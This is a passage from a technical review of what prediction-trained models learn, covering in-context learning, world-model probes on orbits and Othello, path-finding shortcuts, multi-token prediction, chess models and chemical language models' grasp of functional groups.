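Here $X$ contains the inputs, $y$ contains the outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose $w$ is a single number and the training tasks were $w=2$ and $w=5$. The prompt gives $y=3$ for $x=1$ and $y=6$ for $x=2$, so the true value of $w$ is probably about 3. With a noise variance of 0.25, the first method estimates $w$ as 2 and predicts 20 for $x=10$, while ridge regression estimates 2.86 and predicts 28.6.

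With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the known-task method and did badly on new tasks. More data on the same tasks moved the model towards that method when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more data moved the model towards ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as possible. It solved them because it did not fully minimise its training loss, which was higher than the known-task method's would have been.

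This rule clearly holds outside the training distribution, but the new tasks were the same kind of linear problem with the same amount of noise. The objective favoured the other method, so the inductive bias of the network and its training must have led it to learn this rule instead. Mixing different kinds of problem can also speed up learning. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), a 2025 study found that transformers learned several kinds of regression faster together than separately.

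### Inferring a rule or recalling a task

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, located the two strategies inside a small network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of tables, which gave the probability of one symbol following another. A network could infer the table by counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, or recognise which stored table the sequence came from.

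| Tables in the training set | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recalled stored tables and failed on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Inferred new tables at first, then switched to recall |
| More than about 7,000 | Kept inferring (an extrapolation from shorter runs) |

The network used a form of induction head for inference. For recall, it averaged information about neighbouring symbols into a summary of the sequence, called a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced that vector with one from a sequence with a different table, the network's predictions followed the other table.

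The lower threshold came from a race between the two circuits. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up recall by telling the network which table was in use raised it about tenfold. The network relies more on whichever circuit predicts better early in training, so the other gets less training. The result depends on which circuit forms first as well as on which would eventually predict better.

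A network can use recall without memorizing its training sequences. It can recognise a stored table from evidence spread over many symbols, even in a sequence it has never seen. However, only inference worked on tables from outside the training set.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate when each strategy should appear. In their artificial language, each document draws its words independently from one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for $K$ words. For a new topic, the best estimate of a word's probability after $t$ words is

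$$\frac{\text{times the word has appeared} + 1}{t + K}$$

This is the add-one rule that worked poorly on restaurant queries. It is optimal here because every list of probabilities is equally likely to be a topic. The rule is the same for all topics, so the amount of text needed to learn it does not depend on the number of topics. Learning the topics themselves takes more tokens than there are probabilities to learn, which is about $D\times K$, or around 16,000 for 512 topics and 32 words. One-layer transformers matched both predictions.

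Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that as the training text grows, a model will eventually lose the general rule unless something limits its size or training. Raventós and colleagues saw no such loss above their threshold, even after training a small model four times as long. The two results are compatible if those models couldn't store that many tasks. Raventós and colleagues also found that larger versions of the small model needed more tasks to reach the threshold, which supports this explanation. So does Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold, which they attribute to limited storage. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, so these thresholds can't be applied directly to a large language model.

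Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a way to keep the Bayesian account despite Raventós and colleagues' result. They treat training as a choice between strategies, trading off how well each fits the data against how complicated it is. Storing every task becomes more complicated as tasks are added, while a general rule does not. With three adjustable numbers, their model closely predicted transformers' outputs in three kinds of task. A network can also use both strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks that ended up combining stored knowledge with the prompt, and in which the two strategies helped each other develop.

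### When the examples contradict the training text

Researchers can reverse familiar labels to test whether a large language model infers a task from the examples in its prompt or recalls one it learned in training. For example, a prompt might label favourable reviews "NEG" and unfavourable ones "POS". A model that only recognises the task as sentiment classification will still label a new favourable review "POS", while one that infers the rule from the examples will label it "NEG".

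Results are mixed on whether language models can learn reversed labels from examples in the prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small language models could not. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Models given only the prompt struggled badly, but further training on the task helped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, reports that every model it tested, including some with under 1.5 billion parameters, improved on reversed labels as the number of examples grew, and that models with attention improved most.

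Xie and colleagues' account suggests one reason for the disagreement. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against reversed labels, and each example multiplies the odds in their favour by 4. Ten examples would bring the odds to about even, so researchers who used only five would conclude that the model can't learn reversed labels. Consistent with this, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to reverse sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. A mathematical model of gradual belief updating predicted the language model's behaviour on held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.96.

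Large models probably use both strategies. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies one set of attention heads that recognises the task and another that learns which answers go with which inputs. A model that reverses its labels to match the prompt goes against nearly everything its training text suggests, which is close to learning an out-of-distribution rule. The reversal isn't conclusive evidence, because the model could have learned it from games on the web in which people say the opposite of what they mean.

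## Small models tested on new tasks and unseen rules

Nobody knows everything in a large model's training text, so it is hard to be sure that a task such as reversing labels is new to the model. Researchers avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves from a known rule. They then give the model a task that next-token prediction never required and check its answers against the rule.

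### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded each one as a sequence of positions at regular intervals. They rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values, which served as tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

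To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned copies of the model on many small datasets and looked at how each copy filled in the cases it had not seen. The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler world from the same paper, where a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers labelled each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and repeated this for 100 datasets. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that a copy trained on dataset $D$ gives to sequence $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state, here the position where $x$ ends. The two measures are

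$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')]$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and D-IB is high if it often gives different labels to sequences that end in different states. For Othello, the state is the board. A model that labelled everything 0 would get a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. In the table, both scores run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The LSTM is a recurrent network.

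| | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained models' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time in both worlds. Yet pretraining on Othello did not improve the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB. The models tended to treat different states alike when they allowed the same next moves. For pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that Othello models represent a square less well when it has no effect on the next move.

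This is a severe test because the labels are random, so only the exact board predicts them. Pretraining helped a lot on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without pretraining. So the model had learned something reusable about the board, though less than you might expect given that its moves were almost always legal.

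For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as $F = G m_1 m_2/r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five random samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on $r$ or $m_2$. When given the predictions of a simple predictor with access to the true state, the program found Newton's law all five times.

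Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model uses a patchwork of rules that change from sample to sample. The predictions were clearly not Newtonian, but the rules may vary less than the five formulas suggest, because a formula search run on poor predictions will partly fit noise.

### Was the test fair?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the model's design. Tokens 3,500 and 3,501 stand for neighbouring places, but each starts training with its own random list of numbers, called an embedding, so the model has to learn from data that they are close. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe predicted coordinates from token embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Gravity depends on distance, which a model can't calculate accurately without a good map of space.

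In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of possible values $V$:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

If the number of values doubles, keeping the map equally good therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. At larger scales, more data helped less than this formula implies.

Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers. When this model predicted from its own earlier predictions, small errors built up until the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the new models predicted orbits better than the token-based ones at every data size tested. But they had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than the gravitational force. A linear probe recovered the force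 almost perfectly only when the researchers restricted the model's input to the last two positions.

| Past positions the model can use | R² for the ellipse's dimensions | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A little mechanics explains why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

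where $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The terms $2r_t - r_{t-1}$ simply continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model that can use only two positions has nothing left to work out except the acceleration, while one that can use a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

This shows that training on prediction can produce a representation of force, but it is a weak defence of the objective. The ellipse-fitting model had the lower error on long predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by how well they predict would have picked it. The researchers chose the two-position window already knowing what kind of law they were looking for. Liu and colleagues themselves call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. Their test was also easier in one respect than that of Vafa and colleagues, who varied the masses.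 Every planet in Liu and colleagues' test orbited the same sun, so the acceleration depended only on position. As with any probe, finding the force doesn't show that the model would use it in a new task.

Another objection is that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a linear probe. They recovered the inverse-square dependence on distance, even for conditions outside the training range. Across their experiments, which also covered simulated fluids, the correlation with the true quantity could exceed 0.9 with such probes and could fall to about 0.05 with methods that adapt the model. During fine-tuning, the orbit model lost information about quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance from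 the sun, and came to rely on constants such as mass. That would explain some of the strange force laws, since three of the five contain a mass and no distance.

If Internò and colleagues are right, the orbit model had learned more than its fine-tuned copies showed. But people often adapt pretrained models to new tasks by fine-tuning, and what a model learned in pretraining is of little help there if fine-tuning destroys it.

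### Transitions left out of training

It is hard to say exactly what the data implied in the orbit experiments. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built worlds in which they could prove what the data implied. One world has 1,024 numbered states and two actions, L and R. L takes each state to another one chosen at random, and R undoes L. If L takes state 2 to state 1, then R must take state 1 back to state 2.

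The researchers left a tenth of one action's transitions out of training, choosing only those that can be worked out from the rule and the remaining transitions. The training loss doesn't measure performance on the missing transitions, just as it didn't measure performance on sums with more than five digits. A model that predicts the missing transitions correctly must therefore have learned the rule.

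Detkov and Thomson trained models on identical two-step paths in two ways. For example, one path goes from state 2 to state 1 by L, then to state 0 by another L. In next-state training, the model is given "2, L" and predicts 1, then is given "2, L, 1, L" and predicts 0. In compositional training, the model also predicts both states, but it predicts 0 from only "2, L, L", with the intermediate state hidden.

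Models trained on next-state prediction got under 1% of the missing transitions right, although they perfectly fitted the transitions they had seen. Models given compositional training averaged 96% across three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions makes no difference, and one action equals two others in succession. The result held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. Enlarging the next-state transformers from 0.3 million to 10 million parameters did not help, though 10 million is still tiny. In 64% of their errors, the next-state models answered as if the two actions were the same, which the training data contradicted at almost every state.

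A linear model suggests why hiding the intermediate state matters. Let a vector $x_s$ represent state $s$, let a matrix $M_a$ represent action $a$, and let another matrix $U$ turn the result into a prediction, $U M_a x_s$. Next-state training constrains only this product. Replacing every $M_a$ with $GM_a$ and $U$ with $UG^{-1}$, for any invertible $G$, leaves all the predictions unchanged, so $M_a x_s$ need not be the vector that represents the next state. In compositional training, the model must apply a second action to $M_a x_s$, giving $U M_b M_a x_s$, which encourages $M_a x_s to match the next state's vector. If it does, applying L and then R returns every state's vector to itself. With enough different states, this is possible only if $M_R M_L$ is the identity matrix, and then R undoes L everywhere, including on the missing transitions.

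Compositional training has limits too. It never taught models that repeating one action three, four or five times returns to the start. It also did worse on missing transitions that can be inferred only from other missing transitions, which takes more than one round of inference. Detkov and Thomson call the number of rounds the proof depth. After training on two-step paths, accuracy was 95% at depth one, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. Training on three-step paths raised accuracy at depth two by 43 percentage points, while next-state training failed at every depth.

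The researchers saw a similar difference when they fine-tuned pretrained language models on facts about renamed people. Sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never taught the models who Dana's grandparent was, but sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" led to 73% accuracy on questions about grandparents. Neither phrasing taught the models to name a parent's child, perhaps because parents often have several children.

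In compositional training, the model still learns to predict the same paths with cross-entropy loss, but the input differs in how much it reveals. A list of Othello moves doesn't include the state of the board, and stories leave out a great deal that readers have to keep track of. Ordinary text may therefore be closer to compositional training than the orbit data was, since that data gave every planet's position at every step. This may partly explain why Othello models come to represent the board, but nobody has tested it.

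### A shortcut in path-finding

The models in these experiments predicted well on familiar data and failed on something new. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a task on which next-token training fails even when the test problems are of the same kind as the training problems. The model must find a path through a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. For example, one path might run 7→3→8→9 and another 7→5→2→4.

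1. The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 9. The correct answer is 7, 3, 8, 9.
2. To predict 8, the model sees the correct beginning of the answer, "7, 3", and only has to find the link that starts at 3. It can ignore the goal. The same trick gives 9 after 8.
3. Training soon fits these later tokens with the trick, and they stop providing any signal about how to plan.
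4. The step from 7 is the only hard one, because 7 leads to both 3 and 5. The model has to trace the path back from 9 to 8 to 3, and it gets no partial credit if any part of this procedure is wrong.

If the model had to find the right operation for each of five steps, with ten candidates for each, only one of the 100,000 combinations would do better than guessing. The paper calls the trick a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

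With 200,000 training examples, transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1 in *d*, the rate expected from guessing among *d* paths. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't help. When the researchers supplied a random first step, most models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

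A perfect next-token predictor would solve this task, so the failure comes from how training searches for a solution. With two paths, guessing adds 0.69 nats of loss on one token, but gradient descent doesn't find the solution that would remove this loss. The same networks do much better if the answer runs backwards from the goal, because every node then has only one predecessor. This also suggests why written reasoning helps language models, since a model that first writes out the path from the goal to the start has only easy steps to learn.

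### Predicting several tokens at once

The shortcut depends on seeing the previous correct token. Multi-token prediction weakens it by training the model to predict the next *k* tokens from the same context:

$$L = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $p_m$ is the model's prediction for the token *m* places ahead. At 7, a model with *k* = 2 has to predict both the next token, 3, and the one after it, 8, without having seen the 3. When the model generates text, it uses only $p_1$, like any other next-token model.

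*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on graphs with two paths of five nodes each. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had, while those trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples. In a small version of the network, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node that leads to it, so the network worked backwards from the goal.

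Removing the shortcut explains only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, so that the model can never work out the next node from the previous one. Next-token training then improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

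Other results for multi-token prediction are less favourable. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models predicting four tokens failed on graphs with five paths of five nodes, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found modest gains on a block-stacking task, from 45.6% to 51.3% with the smallest training set and from 77.9% to 79.3% with the largest. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training models to predict extra tokens made them worse at predicting the next one. Models trained with that paper's own method, to predict their next internal state, solved close to 100% of path-finding problems.

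Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, two-token training strengthened the step from A to D, which neither route contains. With next-token training, the model learned only the real steps. The same effect can be useful because it gives similar representations to situations that lead to the same future.

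### Outplaying the players it learned from

Next-token prediction has also produced models that play chess better than the players they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers on games from the chess website Lichess, limiting each model to games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models received only the moves as text, without the board or the rules. In matches against a chess program, the models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model limited to 1,500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

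This happened only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less probable tokens. At temperature 1, the model draws moves with the probabilities it has learned. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. If $k$ players contribute equally to the data and $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$, a perfect predictor learns their average:

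$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Sampling moves from this average gives an expected result equal to the players' mean result, which can't be better than the best player's. Choosing the most probable move instead works like a majority vote.

Suppose there are always ten legal moves and one is best. One player always finds it in openings but moves at random in endgames, and another does the reverse. If half the positions are openings, each player makes the best move 55% of the time. Averaging the two players' move probabilities gives the best move a probability of 0.55 in every position and each of the others 0.05, so sampling from the average also produces the best move 55% of the time. Always choosing the most probable move produces it 100% of the time.

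Real players share many mistakes, so the actual effect was much smaller. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions where a blunder would have sharply reduced that chance. A vote helps less when the voters agree, which may be why the third model failed. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the games with the 1,500 limit.

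The chess model played better than the people whose games it was trained on because it left out their errors. The good moves were already in the training distribution, unlike the transitions missing from the training data in Detkov and Thomson's worlds. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources. It can draw on different specialists for different questions, if they mostly write about what they know. It can also combine facts that no single source had put together, if the training text contains enough varied examples of such combinations. The paper's framework does not cover a further possibility, the discovery of new skills.

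## What chemical language models learn about functional groups

Detkov and Thomson knew exactly what their models should have learned because they had written the rules themselves. Chemistry allows a similar check with data that nobody invented, since researchers can compare what a model has learned with what chemists know. Chemists write molecules as lines of characters, and software can work out from each line which atoms bond to which. Public databases contain more than a hundred million such lines. Chemical language models train on these lines by predicting hidden or next tokens, usually without labels for acids, rings or solubility.

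### Molecules as text

The usual notation, SMILES, dates from 1988. Letters stand for atoms (C for carbon, N for nitrogen, O for oxygen), and adjacent atoms in the string are normally bonded. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms because a reader can infer them. Carbon usually forms four bonds, nitrogen three and oxygen two, and any of these bonds not accounted for in the string are to hydrogen.

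Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is written `CC(=O)O`. The second carbon has a single bond to the first, a double bond to the oxygen in parentheses and a single bond to the last oxygen. That carbon and its two oxygens form a carboxylic acid group. This is one of the functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms that give molecules characteristic behaviour. A carboxylic acid group, for example, makes a molecule dissolve more easily in water and less easily in fat.

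If the last character is hidden, leaving `CC(=O)?`, an O makes acetic acid, an N makes acetamide, which contains an amide group, and a C makes acetone, which contains a ketone group. Chlorine and a few other atoms would also fit. With so little context, a model can only go by how common each ending is, but in a longer molecule the other atoms help. In `CCCCCCCCCCCC(=O)?`, the long plain chain of carbons suggests a fatty acid, so O becomes much more likely.

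Suppose that half the molecules with this ending have such a chain, and that the probabilities are as follows:

| What the model takes into account | O (acid) | N (amide) | C (ketone) | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ending | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| The ending, after a long carbon chain | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| The ending, after anything else | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

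A model that distinguishes the two kinds of molecule has an average loss of 0.66 nats on this character instead of 1.03. To distinguish them, it has to treat `C(=O)` as a unit that occurs in many molecules and relate it to the atoms around it. The atoms of a group can also be far apart in the string. In `C(=O)(CCCCCCCCCCC)O`, another way to write the same fatty acid, thirteen characters separate the last oxygen from the rest of the acid group. Training therefore rewards a model for grouping atoms by their bonds as well as by their order in the string.

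Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a chemical language model for learning what functional groups do. No SMILES string records that acids dissolve in water. A model could predict the strings well by learning which groups tend to occur together, without representing anything about how the molecules behave.

### Which groups a probe can find

Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, tested whether models trained on masked-token prediction group atoms in this way. They compared eight pretrained models, three of which share a design, with an untrained model of each of the six designs. They trained linear probes on each layer of every model to detect which of 78 substructures, such as an amide or a particular kind of ring, a molecule contained. The untrained models provide a baseline, because even a network with random parameters passes on a lot of information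 about its input.

| Effect of pretraining, consistent across the models | Substructures |
|---|---|
| Much easier to detect | Carboxylic acids, amides, ketones, phenols |
| Somewhat easier to detect | Aldehydes, imides, other groups with a carbon–oxygen double bond |
| Harder to detect | Thiophene, furan, thiazole, nitrogen atoms in aromatic rings |

Pretraining helped most in the upper layers, though two of the eight models improved little or not at all on average. Untrained models already detected rings well from the first layer. SMILES writes the atoms of aromatic rings in lower case, as in benzene (`c1ccccc1`), so a probe can find these rings by their lower-case letters.

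Unlike rings, acids, amides and ketones have no symbols that mark them. They are written with the same capital letters as most of the molecule, and only the arrangement distinguishes them. The improvement on these groups is therefore better evidence that pretraining teaches a model about structure than the high scores on rings are.

Karnysheva and colleagues suspect that some groups became harder to detect because the pretraining data contained too few examples. When they trained models further on molecules with poorly detected substructures, detection improved. Pretraining may also weaken information that does little to help predict other tokens. In thiophene, written `c1ccsc1`, this could be information about the rare lower-case s, which an untrained network scrambles but doesn't discard.

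A probe can't show whether a model uses what it detects, so the researchers also trained the models to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat (lipophilicity) and in water (solubility). Every pretrained model did better than its untrained counterpart on both tasks. For MolFormer, the best of them, pretraining reduced the typical error from 0.832 to 0.565 on lipophilicity and from 0.808 to 0.587 on solubility. The models' encoding of groups that chemists consider important for lipophilicity changed more during this training than that of other groups, and carboxylic acids became easier to detect in nearly all the models. But making a particular group easier to detect did not reliably improve lipophilicity predictions.

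### Features in three kinds of model

In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine MolFormer's internal representations. They found features for pairs of bonded atoms, which the model seems to reuse in different functional groups. An amide activates one feature for a carbon–oxygen double bond (C=O) and another for a carbon–nitrogen bond. A carboxylic acid activates the same C=O feature and one for a carbon–oxygen single bond. This solves the fill-in problem above efficiently, because one feature covers the bond the groups share and another covers the atom that differs.

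Features for single atoms were common in early layers, and features for atoms in a particular setting became more common in later ones. The researchers expected features for whole functional groups to become more common in the last layers, but found no clear trend. They also found many features that track a token's position in the string, and one that tracks a double-bonded oxygen within a branch, from the opening parenthesis to the closing one.

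In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (December 2025), Varadi, Marosi and Antal trained a 25-million-parameter model on next-token prediction. Some of its features responded to specific functional groups. For example, one responded to the second nitrogen of a urea group and another to fluorine attached to an aromatic ring.

The same study also tested how the model keeps its strings valid by removing individual attention heads. Removing one head involved in closing rings reduced the share of valid molecules from almost 100% to 25%, whereas removing a random head left 90% valid on average. Removing another head, which mainly matched closing parentheses to opening ones, reduced the share to 64%.

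The model also tracked how many bonds each atom could still form. In `CC(=O)`, the second carbon has used three of its four bonds, so the next atom can attach to it only by a single bond. A linear probe read the number of remaining bonds with 99% accuracy. When Varadi and colleagues pushed the representation towards more free bonds, double and triple bonds became more probable, although the most probable token seldom changed. The limit on an atom's bonds is a chemical rule, but a string that breaks it is also invalid SMILES, so learning the chemistry here is the same as learning the notation's grammar.

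Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, a model that turns each molecule into a list of 768 numbers and can rebuild the molecule from them. They looked for the best detector of each of 14 functional groups, as measured by F1, which is 1 when a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. For nitrates, which occur in about one molecule in a thousand, the best sparse-autoencoder feature scored 1.000, while the best single number in the original list scored 0.056. The model had therefore spread this information over many numbers.

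Cohen and colleagues also edited features. In one example, they set the feature for the C=O group to zero, and the model rebuilt the molecule with a five-carbon chain in place of that group and left the rest of the structure intact. So the model uses this feature to write the group. They also report a feature that activated for three drug-like compounds that act on opioid receptors, one of which has a quite different structure from the others. Three compounds are too few to show that the model represents drug action, particularly when the researchers had 6,144 features to search.

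All three designs therefore have features for functional groups or parts of them, whether the model was trained to fill gaps, predict the next token or rebuild molecules. There is much less evidence of features for anything that isn't directly visible in the arrangement of atoms.

### One molecule, many strings

Acetic acid can be written `CC(=O)O`, `OC(C)=O` or `C(C)(=O)O`, depending on where the writer starts and which branch comes first. Software can convert all three to one standard form, canonical SMILES, which most chemical language models train on. A model that represents the molecule itself should respond similarly to all three strings.

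Kenneth and colleagues rewrote 20,000 molecules in up to five ways each. They also made about 300,000 invalid strings by introducing errors such as unmatched parentheses, unclosed rings and atoms with too many bonds. Rewriting a valid molecule disrupted MolFormer's representations more than making the string invalid did. Most of the strongly affected features in early layers tracked position, and the disruption seemed to spread from there to later layers.

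The comparison isn't quite fair, because an error may change only one character while rewriting the string can move nearly all of them. But the rewritten string still describes the same molecule, while the invalid one describes none, so a model that represented only chemistry would show the opposite pattern.

Varadi and colleagues found that rewriting a molecule's string changed few of the active features in the first layers of their next-token model, but more in deeper layers. Some of this change is unavoidable in a next-token model, because a given atom comes after different atoms in two strings for the same molecule. This explanation does not apply to MolFormer, which uses the whole string.

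Sieben and Zimmermann (2026) found in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* that adding rewritten strings to the training data, a remedy that Kenneth and colleagues suggest, made little difference. Their models still gave very different representations to different spellings of the same molecule.

### How much of the benefit needs chemistry

Sieben and Zimmermann's experiments are also the strongest evidence against the idea that these models learn much chemistry. They pretrained a series of 41-million-parameter models in different ways and tested them on 64 datasets of molecular properties, including toxicity, solubility and activity against HIV. For comparison, they gave XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, a list of the small fragments in each molecule and 217 properties computed from its structure. XGBoost needs much less computation, and it did better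 than the language models on almost every dataset.

Masked-token pretraining did help compared with an untrained model. To find out why, the researchers replaced the pretraining molecules with text from which they had removed more and more chemistry:

| Pretraining text | What remains of the chemistry |
|---|---|
| Real SMILES | Everything in the notation |
| SMILES with the tokens of each molecule shuffled | Which tokens occur in the same molecule |
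| Strings generated from pairs of tokens | Which tokens tend to follow which |
| Strings generated from single tokens | How common each token is |
| English Wikipedia articles | Nothing |

Pretraining on Wikipedia recovered much of the benefit of pretraining on SMILES, especially for predicting HIV activity and distinguishing similar molecules with very different effects. This is partly because pretraining leaves the parameters at sizes that suit further learning. Random parameters with the same averages and spread as a pretrained model's gave 8 to 28% of the benefit on most tasks, without any training on text. On two datasets, one on toxicity and one on drugs that block a particular enzyme, some of the benefit appeared only with real SMILES.

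In another test, the researchers changed one detail of a molecule at a time, such as a single atom, and checked whether a classifier could tell the original from the edited version using a model's representations. Pretrained models did no better than untrained ones. Sieben and Zimmermann explain that an untrained transformer roughly mixes token counts, so any edit that changes a token changes the representation in a consistent way. The untrained model failed when the two molecules had the same tokens, as when a group moves to a different position on a ring.

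This result need not conflict with Karnysheva and colleagues' finding that pretraining made many groups easier to detect, because the two studies measured different things. Many single-atom edits change which tokens are present, and even an untrained network preserves that difference. Telling an acid from a molecule with a separate ketone and alcohol depends on how the same tokens are arranged. Sieben and Zimmermann also report that a linear readout predicted the computed properties with a median R² of 0.59 from the masked-token model, compared with 0.34 from the untrained one. So pretraining organised information about structure, even if most of the practical benefit came from elsewhere.

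Karnysheva and colleagues tested no models pretrained on non-chemical text, so some of the improvement they found could come from parameter values of a better size. Probing a Wikipedia-trained model for carboxylic acids would show how much. If it detected them as well as a model trained on molecules, the probing results would be weak evidence that the chemical models had learned chemistry.

The training objective also matters. Models that Sieben and Zimmermann trained to predict the 217 computed properties did better on the datasets than those trained to fill in tokens. When the researchers shuffled the properties among the molecules, the resulting models did worse than untrained ones. The models trained on the correct properties had clearly learned a link between structure and properties, but they learned it from labels that the strings don't contain.

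### Lower loss without better designs

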